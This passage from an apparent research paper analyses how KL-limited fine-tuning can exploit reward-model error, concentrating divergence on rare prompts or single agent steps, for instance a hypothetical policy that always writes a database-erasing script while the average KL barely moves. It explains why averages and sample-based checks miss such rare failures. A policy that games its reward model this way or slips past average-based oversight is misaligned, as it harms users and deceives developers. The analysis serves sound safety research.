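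At a common λ, a prompt receives λψ_x′(λ) − ψ_x(λ) nats, so the budget goes mainly to prompts where the error has a heavy right tail. If the error on prompt x is normal with standard deviation σ_x, then

K_x = λ²σ_x²/2

exploited error on x = λσ_x²

Setting the average of K_x to K gives λ = √(2K / E_x[σ_x²]), and the average exploited error is √(2K × E_x[σ_x²]). Each prompt's share of the budget is proportional to its error variance.

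### One prompt in a hundred

Suppose that the error has σ = 10 on 1% of prompts and σ = 1 on the rest, and that K = 2. The mean variance is 1.99, so λ is about 1.42. The table compares the worst case with two other ways of spending the same average budget:

| Division of the budget | KL, rare prompts | KL, other prompts | Exploited error, rare prompts | Exploited error, other prompts | Average exploited error |
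|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case for the average | 100.5 | 1.0 | 142 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Equal on every prompt | 2 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 2.2 |
| All on the rare prompts | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 2.0 |

The average exploited error changes little from row to row, while the error on the rare prompts varies tenfold. The figure of 142 is only illustrative, because a real error is unlikely to follow a normal distribution as far as 14 standard deviations from its mean. But the policy will still divide its KL budget unevenly between prompts whenever the error's spread differs this much between them.

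Ordinary training produces a similar pattern without targeting error. A single β sets how strongly the proxy reward tilts the policy on every prompt, so the prompts where the proxy reward varies most get the most KL. If the true reward has standard deviation 1 on every prompt and is independent of the error, then at K = 2 training uses 68 nats on each rare prompt and 1.3 on each of the others, and exploits 116 units of error on each rare prompt.

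With independent error, the true reward still rises by about 1.2 on every prompt. If the error on the rare prompts instead has a correlation of −0.5 with the true reward, the true reward falls by 4.7 on those prompts. The average over all prompts still rises by 1.1, so a developer who checked only that average, even with perfect accuracy, would see an improvement and miss the drop on the rare prompts.

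### What an average says about a small group

Because a KL divergence is never negative, a group of prompts with share ρ can receive at most K/ρ nats per prompt, and it receives that much if the policy leaves all other prompts alone. The exploited error on the group is therefore at most

inf over λ > 0 of (K/ρ + ψ_G(λ))/λ

where ψ_G is the average of ψ_x over the group. If the error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ on each prompt in the group, this limit is at most σ√(2K/ρ). For K = 2 and a group of one prompt in 10,000, it equals 200σ, although such a group can add at most 0.02σ to the overall average.

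Suppose that 1% of prompts ask for help with a database, and that on these prompts one in a million of the reference policy's responses is a script that erases the database. A policy that always writes that script on these prompts, and matches the reference policy on all others, has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats on the database prompts but only 0.14 nats averaged over all prompts. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the policy had hardly changed.

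The average limits how many prompts can have a large divergence. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction K/k of prompts can have a divergence of k nats or more. With K = 2, at most 2% of prompts can reach 100 nats, but the inequality does not show which ones. In the worst case above, a developer who estimates the average from 100 random prompts has a 37% chance of drawing none of the rare 1%, and would then get an estimate of about 1 nat instead of 2.

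If the error is heavy-tailed on any group that makes up a positive share of the prompts, ψ_x(λ) is infinite there for every positive λ, so the average bound is infinite too. For example, suppose 1% of prompts have the power-law error from earlier, with P(e > t) = t⁻³. A policy can raise the probability of errors above a billion to one in a million on those prompts, which exploits 1,500 units there and 15 on average over all prompts. The average KL divergence is less than a millionth of a nat. The bound can also be infinite when every prompt has normal error, if the variances differ so widely that their mean over prompts is infinite.

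### Averaging ψ over prompts

The earlier derivation for many prompts applied the inequality to the joint distribution of prompts and responses. That gives a valid bound, but a looser one, because it uses

ψ_joint(λ) = log E_x[exp ψ_x(λ)]

By Jensen's inequality, this is at least E_x[ψ_x(λ)], even after centring the error on each prompt. The two are equal only if ψ_x(λ) is the same for almost every prompt.

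In the 1% example at K = 2, the joint bound is 8.7 and the averaged bound is 2.8. The joint worst case uses 0.8 nats to raise the share of rare prompts from 1% to 31%, which no tuned policy can do, and the remaining 1.2 nats to change the responses.

Fitting one sub-Gaussian parameter to the pooled errors loosens the limit further. The smallest parameter that works at every λ is 10, the value for the worst prompts, and it gives a limit of 20. The averaged version needs only the root mean square of the per-prompt parameters, about 1.41.

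*Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for decisions such as choosing a patient's treatment. A treatment's outcome may change between the training data and later use, while the mix of patients stays the same. Earlier methods guarded against changes in the joint distribution of patients and outcomes. Wang and colleagues argue that this is needlessly conservative, since it protects against shifts that cannot happen.

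The joint bound is useful when the prompts can change too. If the rare prompts became 10% of requests after deployment, the worst-case policy's average exploited error would rise from 2.8 to 15.5. To cover such a change, K must include the divergence between the old and new prompt distributions, plus the average KL divergence of the responses under the new prompt distribution.

### Caps and penalties for individual prompts

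A cap of K nats on every prompt prevents the policy from concentrating its KL budget on a few prompts. The worst case then has a separate λ for each prompt, and the overall bound is the average of the per-prompt bounds. Wang and colleagues use a cap of this kind, so their method must estimate a function of the patient's characteristics, whereas the joint approach estimates only one number. For normal error, the bound is √(2K) times the mean of σ_x, which is the 2.2 in the table.

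With equal caps, the exploited error can still reach 20 on the rare prompts. Limiting it to 2 on every prompt would require a cap of 2/σ_x² nats, which is 0.02 on the rare prompts. The cap should therefore shrink as the error variance grows, whereas training with a common λ produces more KL on prompts with higher error variance.

Mroueh proves the best-of-n KL formula, log n − (n−1)/n, for each prompt separately before averaging, so best-of-16 uses at most 1.84 nats on any prompt. Even if it selected the response with the largest error, it would exploit only 17.7 units on the rare prompts in the example.

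In reinforcement learning, the usual reason for limiting the average KL divergence is computational. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) proves that an update improves the policy if its predicted gain exceeds a penalty based on the largest KL divergence in any state. Capping the divergence in every state would create too many constraints, so the paper caps the average and reports that the two constraints perform similarly in experiments. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves a worst-case guarantee for the average version. Both papers limit the distance from the previous policy, not from a fixed reference. Their guarantees also concern expected return, which can improve while behaviour in a rare state gets much worse.

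A developer can avoid handling thousands of separate constraints by penalising only the excess over a cap c:

E_x[max(K_x − c, 0)]

This is zero only if almost every prompt is within the cap, and a prompt below the cap can't offset one above it. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) applies the same method to a safety cost. When training constrained only the average cost, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe near the end of training. When training penalised each response's excess cost instead, only a few were. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues against enforcing safety on every response, because the worst violation would then drive optimization and make it brittle. Its method penalises any excess in the average cost, so safe responses can offset unsafe ones. Neither paper tests a per-prompt cap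 on KL.

Another option is a penalty coefficient that depends on the prompt. If the proxy reward is normal with standard deviation σ_U,x on prompt x, setting β_x = σ_U,x/√(2K) makes the KL divergence from π0 exactly K nats on each prompt. This is equivalent to dividing the proxy reward by its standard deviation on that prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, similarly divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of responses to the same prompt. But GRPO measures the standard deviation under the current policy, so it does not guarantee equal divergence from π0.

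For requests that a developer already considers dangerous, a worst-group bound is often more practical. The developer measures the average KL divergence on each category of such requests and uses it in place of K/ρ. If the divergence on database prompts were 0.5 nats, the bound for that group would use 0.5, however small the group's share of all prompts. The developer must choose the categories in advance, and the average for a broad category can still be low when the divergence on a few dangerous prompts within it is high.

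### Evidence from training

No one appears to have directly measured how training distributes KL from the reference policy across prompts. Published figures are mostly averages. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports a mean of 0.082 nats per token after preference training, measured on the correct answers to one extraction task, and warns that drift on other tasks may be larger. At that rate a 500-token response would accumulate 41 nats, though the paper describes the drift as mild.

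The closest evidence comes from training with verifiable rewards, where a program marks each answer right or wrong. In *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) grouped prompts by how many of eight sampled answers were correct. The probabilities of correct answers moved further from their values under the previous policy on prompts with few correct answers than on easy prompts, and this difference persisted or grew during training. This supports the claim that updates are uneven, but they measured the ratio between successive policies on correct answers, not KL divergence from the reference.

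Some of this unevenness is expected when all prompts share the same λ. With a reward of 0 or 1 and β = 0.2, the best policy uses 2.1 nats of KL on a prompt that the reference policy solves 1% of the time, and 0.10 nats on one that the reference policy solves 90% of the time. It uses only 0.0006 nats on a prompt that the reference policy solves once in a million attempts, because the reward is too small to justify a large shift.

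Jia and colleagues want the divergence to be more uneven across prompts. Standard algorithms clip the probability ratio at a fixed limit, and theirs raises this limit for correct answers on hard prompts. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 41.3% to 44.0%. If the checker is reliable, a developer wants a large divergence on a hard prompt, and a uniform cap would prevent it. If the reward model is unreliable, the same flexibility lets the policy exploit the reward model's errors.

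Experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues give indirect evidence in the other direction. Best-of-n uses nearly the same KL on each prompt, yet it came close to the limit on proxy reward, so dividing the KL unevenly could have gained little on their two tasks. But this evidence concerns the spread of the proxy reward, and the error could still vary widely between prompts, especially on rare ones that hardly affect the average.

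### Steps within a response or trajectory

The same concentration can occur within a single response. By the chain rule, the response's KL divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. A KL budget limits only this total, so a few tokens can account for most of it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that implementations usually spread the KL penalty over the tokens but give the reward only at the end.

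Write h for the text so far and define

W(h) = (1/λ) log E_π0[exp(λe) | h]

The worst-case policy multiplies the reference probability of each next token a by exp(λ(W(h, a) − W(h))), with the same λ at every step. Tokens that do not affect W add nothing to the KL divergence, and the largest contributions come from choices that make large errors possible or rule them out.

An agent might take 1,000 steps and, at one of them, either ask for confirmation or delete files immediately. The reference policy deletes the files with probability 0.001 at that step. Making deletion certain takes 6.9 nats of KL divergence, or 0.0069 nats per step averaged over the trajectory. If only 1% of the tuned policy's trajectories reach that decision, the average is 0.069 nats per trajectory. Unlike the mix of prompts, the chance of reaching the decision depends partly on the policy, which can raise it by diverging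 further from the reference.

The correct bound must therefore take the logarithm of an exponential average only over the agent's choices, which the policy controls, and use ordinary averages over prompts and random events in the environment. We compute W backwards from the end of the trajectory, setting W(h, a) to the ordinary average of W over the possible results of action a. The bound is then K/λ plus the average of W at the start, minus the average error under π0.

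Suppose an agent runs a risky command with probability 0.01 under the reference policy. When run, the command causes an error of 100 with probability 0.01, and the agent cannot change that probability. With a KL budget of one nat, a policy can raise the probability of running the command to 0.36, and the exploited error is 0.35. Applying the inequality to whole trajectories gives a limit of 15.5, because it also allows the probability that the command causes the error to change.

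Capping the KL divergence at each step limits how much of it can concentrate on one decision. With a cap of 0.01 nats, the probability of immediate deletion can rise only from 0.1% to about 0.8%. But over 100 such opportunities, the probability of at least one deletion can rise from 9.5% to 56%, with a total divergence of at most one nat.

Evidence for concentration is stronger for tokens than for prompts. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared next-token distributions before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the distributions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions after training with *DAPO* (2025), which omits the KL penalty, and at more than 98% with another method. Training can therefore leave most next-token distributions almost unchanged even without a KL penalty. On average, the differences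 were largest near the start of a response.

Inserting a small share of the tuned model's tokens into the original model's answers recovered the gain in accuracy, and the reverse substitution removed it. The team measured Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that cannot exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69 at any position, so their results do not show how many nats of KL each token used. Raising a token's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 takes 6.9 nats of KL but gives a Jensen–Shannon divergence below 0.69.

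How concentrated the KL is also depends on the algorithm. On 30 hard mathematics prompts, *Rebellious Student* (2026) found that GRPO stayed close to the original model at most positions, while a method designed to encourage exploration changed far more of them. That method was also over ten times as likely as GRPO to make a token the top choice when the original model gave it a probability below 0.1%. Raising such a token from 0.1% to 50% uses 2.8 nats of KL in a single step.

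Some algorithms deliberately relax the KL penalty at particular steps. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weights each token's penalty by a power of the model's earlier certainty, which leaves more freedom where the model was unsure. On a simple arithmetic task, this did slightly better than the standard penalty over a wide range of exponents, though with large error margins. However, the weighted total can be much smaller than the actual KL divergence. A token with a weight of 0.01 and a divergence of 10 nats adds only 0.1 to the total, so a developer who wants to apply the change-of-measure bound must also record the unweighted divergence.

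## Estimating the error's moment-generating function from samples

Every limit that a KL budget puts on exploited error depends on ψ, which depends on the proxy error's distribution under the reference policy. A developer can compute KL divergences from the two policies' probabilities, but estimating ψ requires people to judge the true reward of responses, and they can judge only a limited number.

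### The plain estimator

Draw N responses from the reference policy π0, have trusted people judge the true reward of each on the proxy's scale, and subtract to get the errors e_1, …, e_N. Write ē for their average. The plain estimate replaces the expectations in ψ with sample averages:

ψ̂(λ) = log( (1/N) Σ_i exp(λe_i) ) − λē

The sample average of the exponentials is unbiased, but its logarithm underestimates ψ(λ) on average, by Jensen's inequality. For large N, the shortfall is about χ²(π_λ‖π0)/(2N), where π_λ is the policy tilted by the error. If the error is standard normal, λ = 2 and N = 10,000, the shortfall is about 0.003, compared with ψ(2) = 2.

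Minimising (K + ψ̂(λ))/λ over λ lowers the result further, because the minimum tends to fall where ψ̂ is too small. Both biases make the estimated bound too low, which understates the risk. Independent mistakes by the judges instead raise ψ̂(λ), by about λ²s²/2 if the mistakes are normal with standard deviation s. The data do not include failures that every judge misses.

The resulting plug-in bound is the most that reweighting the N sampled responses can raise their average error when the new weights have a KL divergence of at most K nats from uniform weights. Putting all the weight on the response with the largest error raises the average the most, and the KL divergence is then log N nats. When K is at least log N, the plug-in bound is therefore the largest error in the sample minus the sample average.

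### A failure missing from the sample

Take the earlier failure that has an error of 10 and occurs once in a million responses. At λ = 2,

E_π0[exp(2e)] ≈ 1 + exp(20)/1,000,000 ≈ 486

and the logarithm is about 6.2. Almost all of this average comes from the failures. As noted earlier, a sample of 10,000 responses has a 99% chance of missing them, and the estimate is then exactly 0. If one failure does turn up, it counts for a hundred times its true share and the estimate jumps to 10.8. Averaged over many such samples, the estimate is 0.11.

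When the sample contains no failures, the plug-in bound is zero at every KL budget, although a policy with a budget of one nat can exploit 0.95 units of error. The usual standard error doesn't reveal this underestimate, because all 10,000 values of exp(2e) are equal and the standard error is therefore also zero.

A confidence limit on the failure rate is more informative. If failures have probability p, a sample of N contains none with probability (1 − p)^N, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N. After 10,000 responses without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.03%. If all errors are also known to lie between 0 and 10, then ψ(2) can be anything from 0 to 11.9.

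This range is wide, but it still gives a useful limit at small budgets. The table shows the largest exploitable error consistent with seeing no failure:

| Responses judged, none a failure | 95% limit on failure rate | K = 0.1 | K = 1 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.49 | 2.7 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.28 | 1.8 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.13 | 1.05 | 8.2 |
| Exact value at a rate of one in a million | – | 0.12 | 0.95 | 7.6 |

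With 10,000 judged responses, the estimated bound on proxy error at a KL limit of one nat is about twice the exact value. At ten nats, it is no tighter than the known maximum error.

All of these limits assume that the error never exceeds 10. If the unseen failure could be the script that erases a database, with an error of 1,000.9, the upper limit on ψ(2) would rise from 11.9 to about 1,994. Without a known maximum error, there is no upper limit on ψ(2).

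### How many samples a KL budget needs

The exponential moment is the normalising constant of the tilted policy π_λ, and estimating it from π0 is a form of importance sampling, which uses samples from one distribution to compute an average under another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that under fairly general conditions the necessary and sufficient number of samples is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence. In the notation used here,

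N ≈ exp(KL(π_λ‖π0)) = exp(λψ′(λ) − ψ(λ))

If some tilted policy uses the whole budget K, this divergence equals K at the λ that gives the best bound. The developer therefore needs about exp(K) judged responses, which is 150 for 5 nats, 22,000 for 10 nats and 485 million for 20 nats.

Most of the exponential moment comes from typical responses of π_λ. By the argument behind Cramér's theorem, π0 produces such a response about once in exp(K) draws, so a smaller sample usually contains none. For the rare failure at λ = 2, the divergence K is 13.8 nats and exp(K) is about 960,000 samples, roughly the number needed to see one failure.

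The rule is accurate only on a logarithmic scale. The theorem allows for a window whose width depends on how much the log density ratio varies under π_λ. For normal error at K = 10, the log density ratio has a standard deviation of 4.5, so a shift of one standard deviation changes the sample size by a factor of almost 90. The explicit error bounds are far looser, and in the same case would require about 35 billion samples to guarantee an average relative error of about one half. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to optimise these bounds. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) also points out that their theorems are more precise than the simple threshold in their abstract.

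A calculation based on variance would give a larger required sample size. The relative variance of exp(λe) is χ²(π_λ‖π0), and *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the gap between exp(KL) and 1 + χ² has no upper limit. The variance can even be infinite while the KL divergence is finite. For exponential error with mean 1, this happens when 1/2 ≤ λ < 1, the range a developer would use for budgets above 0.31 nats. The estimate still converges in this range, but the usual error bars are invalid because they assume finite variance.

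To estimate the tighter bound that averages ψ_x over prompts, the developer needs these sample sizes for each prompt. With only a few responses per prompt, each ψ̂_x is too low, and adding more prompts doesn't remove the bias. With one response per prompt, every ψ̂_x is zero. Pooling the errors from all prompts avoids this bias but estimates the looser joint bound.

### Checks that a sample can fail to trigger

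Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a developer cannot rely on the estimated variance to detect that a sample is too small. For any tolerance, the variance test is very likely to indicate convergence at some sample size that depends only on the tolerance, not on the distributions. The proof is conceptual, since at a tolerance of 0.1 that sample size can be as large as 10³⁰³. They also give a practical example, in which the sampling distribution is 100 tosses of a fair coin and the target is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout and wrongly indicated convergence.

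They propose checking how much of the total weight belongs to the single largest sample:

max_i exp(λe_i) / Σ_i exp(λe_i)

If the average of this share over repeated batches is small, say below 0.01, the sample is probably large enough. The check catches many cases where one response dominates the sum, but it can't detect a response that is missing from the sample. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a counterexample where one such rare point holds half of the target's probability. In the rare-failure example with batches of 1,000, the average share is 0.002, so the check passes. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) suggests monitoring an effective sample size, which is N divided by the exponential of the KL divergence between the sample's weights and equal weights. If the sample contains no failures, the weights are equal and the effective sample size is the full N.

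### The false straight line

Rohwer, Angeletti and Touchette (2014), in *Convergence of large deviation estimators*, study the same estimator for physical quantities such as work and heat. When λ is large, the biggest error in the sample dominates the sum of exponentials, so

ψ̂(λ) ≈ λ(e_max − ē) − log N

At large λ, the sample estimate of ψ, the error's log moment-generating function, is close to a straight line in λ whose slope is the largest error in the sample. If the error has a maximum and the sample includes it, the true ψ approaches a line with the same slope. Otherwise the line is an artefact of the finite sample, and its slope changes from sample to sample.

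For normal error, Rohwer and colleagues find that the estimate is reliable up to a λ that grows like √(log N). Under the exp(KL) rule, this threshold is where λ²/2 equals log N, so λ = √(2 log N), or about 3.7 standard units for N = 1,000. Ordinary error bars are valid only up to half the threshold, because the variance of exp(λe) depends on the exponential moment at 2λ.

The plug-in bound is too low beyond the threshold. With 1,000 samples of standard normal error and a KL budget of 10 nats, the bound equals the largest sampled error minus the sample mean, which is about 3.2 on average, while the exact limit is 4.5.

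For power-law error, the estimate does not converge for any positive λ. It is finite for every sample, even though ψ is infinite. With P(e > t) = t⁻³ and a budget of 14 nats, the plug-in bound averages about 28 for 10,000 samples and 134 for a million. The developer could tell that no finite bound exists only by seeing the plug-in bound grow with the number of samples.

Rohwer and colleagues suggest splitting the data into batches and finding the λ at which the estimated slope of ψ varies most between them. *Convergence to the asymptotic large deviation limit* (2023) uses such maxima to mark where its own estimates can be trusted. The method suits the change-of-measure bound because the bound holds at any positive λ, so the developer can discard values above the threshold and only make the bound looser. However, the method cannot detect a rare failure that is missing from every batch, because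 the batches will then agree.

They also report that the estimator converges quickly for variables with two values, and illustrate this with 20 samples of a variable that equals 1 with probability 0.4. The rare failure also has two values, but its estimate becomes reasonable only after both have appeared, which takes about a million draws.

### A logarithmic ceiling

A better estimator would not remove the difficulty. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information, estimated from N samples and valid for every distribution, cannot exceed a constant times log N. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states a version for KL divergence. If the lower bound is valid with probability at least 1 − δ, then it is at most log N with probability at least 1 − 4δ.

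The change-of-measure inequality carries this result over to ψ. It can be written as

KL(π‖π0) ≥ E_π[f] − log E_π0[exp f]

so anyone who could certify a small value for the last term from N samples could also certify a large KL divergence. The ceiling on the second certificate is a ceiling on the first.

If the error lies between 0 and B and none of N judged responses is a failure, the confidence limit on the failure probability implies a limit on ψ(λ) of about λB − log(N/3) when λ is large. Once K reaches log(N/3), the limit on exploited error is B, which is already the known maximum. At 10 nats, a developer would need more than 66,000 judged responses without a single failure to certify a lower limit.

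### Estimating the reward gain

Monteiro Paes and colleagues built estimators from their covariance formula, which gives the gain of the proxy-tilted policy in terms of π0 alone. They draw n responses to a query from π0 and average the proxy reward U, the weight exp(U/β), and the product of the two, where β is the penalty coefficient. Dividing the average product by the average weight estimates the mean reward after tuning, and subtracting the average of U gives an estimate of the gain. The same averages also give an estimate of the KL divergence.

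They tested the estimators on summaries of Reddit posts, using a one-billion-parameter model, and on safe answers to harmful prompts, using a seven-billion-parameter model. The estimated gain typically settled with fewer than 1,000 samples per query. It converged more slowly at weak penalties, where exp(U/β) gives most of the weight to a few high-reward responses. They used 10,000 samples per query for their final curves of gain against KL divergence. Curves from 10 or 100 samples underestimated the gain and stopped too early.

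The curves stop early because the estimated divergence is the KL divergence of n weights from equal weights, which can't exceed log n. This maximum is 4.6 nats for 100 samples, 6.9 for 1,000 and 9.2 for 10,000. On the safety task, the curve from 10,000 samples ends at 9.14 nats, so the sample size probably determines where it ends. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say about 1,000 samples are enough to trace the limits reliably, but a curve from 1,000 samples can't extend beyond 6.9 nats.

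This also weakens part of their evidence that best-of-n is nearly optimal. At the large-divergence end of the curve, almost all the weight is on the best of 10,000 responses, so the estimated limit is close to what best-of-10,000 achieves. The two maximum gains on the safety task were 2.76 and 2.72, but the method makes agreement at that end almost automatic. The agreement at small divergences is still real evidence.

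The estimators are for the proxy reward, which a reward model can compute with little compute time. Replacing U with e in the first factor of the covariance would estimate the exploited error of the proxy-tilted policy, but each response would need a trusted judgement, and collecting ten thousand human judgements per query is unrealistic. The result would also apply to only one policy. Bounding the error for every policy within the KL budget requires the average of exp(λe).

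### Tail tests on reward models

Kwa and colleagues asked the less demanding question of whether rewards have light or heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each of two reward models, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and a medium one, Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 7B-chat.

One of their tools was the Hill plot. For each k, it divides each of the k largest values in the sample by the (k+1)-th largest and plots the average logarithm of these ratios. For a power-law tail t^(−a), this average estimates 1/a and levels off as k varies. If it doesn't level off, the plot provides no evidence of a power law.

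Pythia's rewards on random tokens looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's on text that Llama wrote. Starling's rewards on random tokens were heavier-tailed than normal, but it was unclear whether they were heavy-tailed. One outlier suggested they were, and the Hill estimate was near 0.20 over part of its range but fluctuated elsewhere. A stable value of 0.20 would mean a tail that decays like t⁻⁵. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the result on Llama's text because a language model is a more reasonable reference policy than random tokens.

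These tests give little information about the far tail. A kind of response that does not appear among 16,000 samples could still have a probability of almost 0.02%. The Hill plot is also designed to detect power laws, but some heavy tails, such as exp(−√t), decay faster than any power. The Hill estimate drifts towards zero for those tails, as it does for light ones.

To look further out, Kwa and colleagues searched for high-reward sequences with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method that repeatedly changes tokens to raise a score. Llama gives the best sequence they found a log-probability of −1,339.70. Suppose a policy produces it 1% of the time and otherwise matches Llama. The divergence is about

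0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.70) ≈ 13.35 nats

and the average reward rises by only about 0.026. (The printed calculation gives both totals correctly only if two signs are reversed.) That is more than 500 nats per unit of reward, so this sequence is no threat under any ordinary KL budget.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search was not exhaustive, since there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. It also targeted the wrong kind of sequence for a KL-limited policy. An average log-probability of −10 per token is close to that of random tokens, while the dangerous responses combine a large error with a moderate probability. A search for them would reward high probability under π0 as well as high U. The calculation also treats the sequence as a single string. If a huge number of similar strings share the quirk that raises the reward, their combined probability is much higher, and a policy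 needs correspondingly less KL divergence to exploit the quirk.

### From light-tailed reward to light-tailed error

Kwa and colleagues measured the proxy U but not V. They take a light-tailed U as strong evidence that the error e is light-tailed too. They acknowledge that U could be light-tailed while e and V are both heavy-tailed, but they consider this unusual and do not expect it in practice.

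It may be more common than they suggest, because a disaster that the proxy misses, like the script that erases a database, has a huge error but an ordinary U. If the damage from such scripts follows a power law, so does the error, even when the reward model's scores all lie in [0, 1], and no number of samples of U would reveal this.

A test of the proxy's tail can detect extremely high scores for worthless text. If V is bounded or known to have a light left tail, a light right tail in U implies a light right tail in e.

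### Why a low test error is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error or its accuracy on held-out data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low regret, the gap in true reward between the best policy and the one that training produces. But for any fixed level of test error, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model with that error to produce a policy with high regret. Similar problems remain when training regularizes the policy, as RLHF does.

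The two results are consistent because a "sufficiently low" average error has to be very small. An average absolute error of ε allows an error of up to ε/p on a response with probability p. The one-in-a-million failure, for example, contributes only 0.00001 to the average error. To rule out large errors everywhere, ε must be small compared with the probability of the rarest response that matters.

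Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a guarantee that shows the same problem in numbers. If U and V both lie between −B and B, then at penalty coefficient β, tuning on the proxy instead of the true reward loses at most

(exp(2B/β)/β) × σ_V × (root mean square error)

where σ_V is the standard deviation of V under π0. With B = 1, σ_V = 0.5 and a root mean square error of 0.01, the possible loss is 0.04 at β = 1. At β = 0.1 the formula gives 24 million, although no loss can exceed 2.

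Accuracy on preference data can be even less informative, because the data may not determine the error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe raters who compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers and refusals only with other refusals. Adding M to the reward of every helpful answer and subtracting M from every refusal leaves these comparisons unchanged, so the training loss is the same for any M. A policy can exploit this error, unlike a constant added to the reward of every response to a prompt. If π0 refuses half the time and M = 5, a policy that never refuses can exploit 5 units of error with a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from π0.

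They conclude that reward models must learn from the strength of preferences as well as their direction. In this example, a modest number of comparisons between answers and refusals would also fix the offset.

### What further assumptions buy

Knowing the error's range helps the most. A sample with no failures then gives a finite limit on the exploitable error at every KL budget, as in the table above, without any assumption about the shape of the tail. To establish the range, however, the developer has to justify a lower limit on V.

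The developer can also extrapolate the tail by fitting a distribution to the largest observed errors and computing ψ from the fit. This can reach budgets far above log N, but the result depends mostly on the choice of distribution. With 10,000 samples, a Student t-distribution with 100 degrees of freedom is very hard to distinguish from a normal one, yet its ψ is infinite for every positive λ. Extrapolation also assumes that rare failures belong to the same distribution as ordinary errors, even though the database script has nothing to do with whether a reward model slightly overrates long answers.

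Targeted search can find failures that random sampling would miss. Because we can compute the probability a language model assigns to any string, each failure found gives a lower bound on ψ and on the exploitable error, but a search that finds none does not give an upper bound.

Once the developer knows about a type of failure, they can measure it with few samples. Suppose another policy s produces the one-in-a-million failure half the time and otherwise behaves like π0. The developer draws responses from s and averages exp(λe) × π0/s, which has the same expectation under s as exp(λe) has under π0. At λ = 2, 100 responses give the exponential moment to within about 10%. Sampling from π0 would take about 100 million responses to reach the same accuracy. This reduction applies only to failures that s is designed to produce, and the estimate may still miss others.

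Ensembles use disagreement between several reward models as a sign of error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded and that independently trained models are correct on average for every response. They prove that when a policy is tuned on the average of n such models, its true reward converges to that of a policy tuned on V at a rate of 1/√n. The constant in their proof contains the same factor exp(2B/β), so the guarantee requires a very large n when the penalty is weak.

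The assumption that the models are correct on average is also hard to accept. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested preferred wrong answers without a hedge. If each model's error is a shared part plus independent noise, averaging removes the noise but not the shared part. The models' disagreement measures only the noise, so it can be close to zero even on responses that every model overrates.

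## What measured overoptimization curves show

With a gold reward model in place of human judges, researchers can score any number of responses and plot both proxy and true reward against KL divergence. The exploited error is the gain in proxy reward minus the gain in true reward.

### Gold and proxy scores up to ten nats

Gao and colleagues set the baseline for this kind of experiment in 2022. Their 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90% of these labels, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. They used best-of-n and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that they ran mostly without a KL penalty.

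The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d = √KL(π‖π0), the gold gains fit these formulas:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β) with a gain of α²/(4β), and the gain returns to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning formula peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and its gain returns to zero at e² ≈ 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

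Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-60,000, at about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the results well. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, they could hold α fixed, and larger proxies had a smaller β.

The reinforcement-learning formula cannot hold at very small divergences. Under it, the gain divided by d grows without limit as d approaches zero, but the change-of-measure bound limits that ratio to about √2 for a gold score with unit variance. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and tried formulas with a finite slope at zero, but these extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

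The curves are averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts are much less orderly. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 chose "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

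The gold model is also only a substitute for human judgment. If the proxy and the gold model overrate the same responses, the measured gap between their scores doesn't include that shared error. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models among their study's limitations, along with mismatches between labels and what people want.

### The gap between proxy and gold

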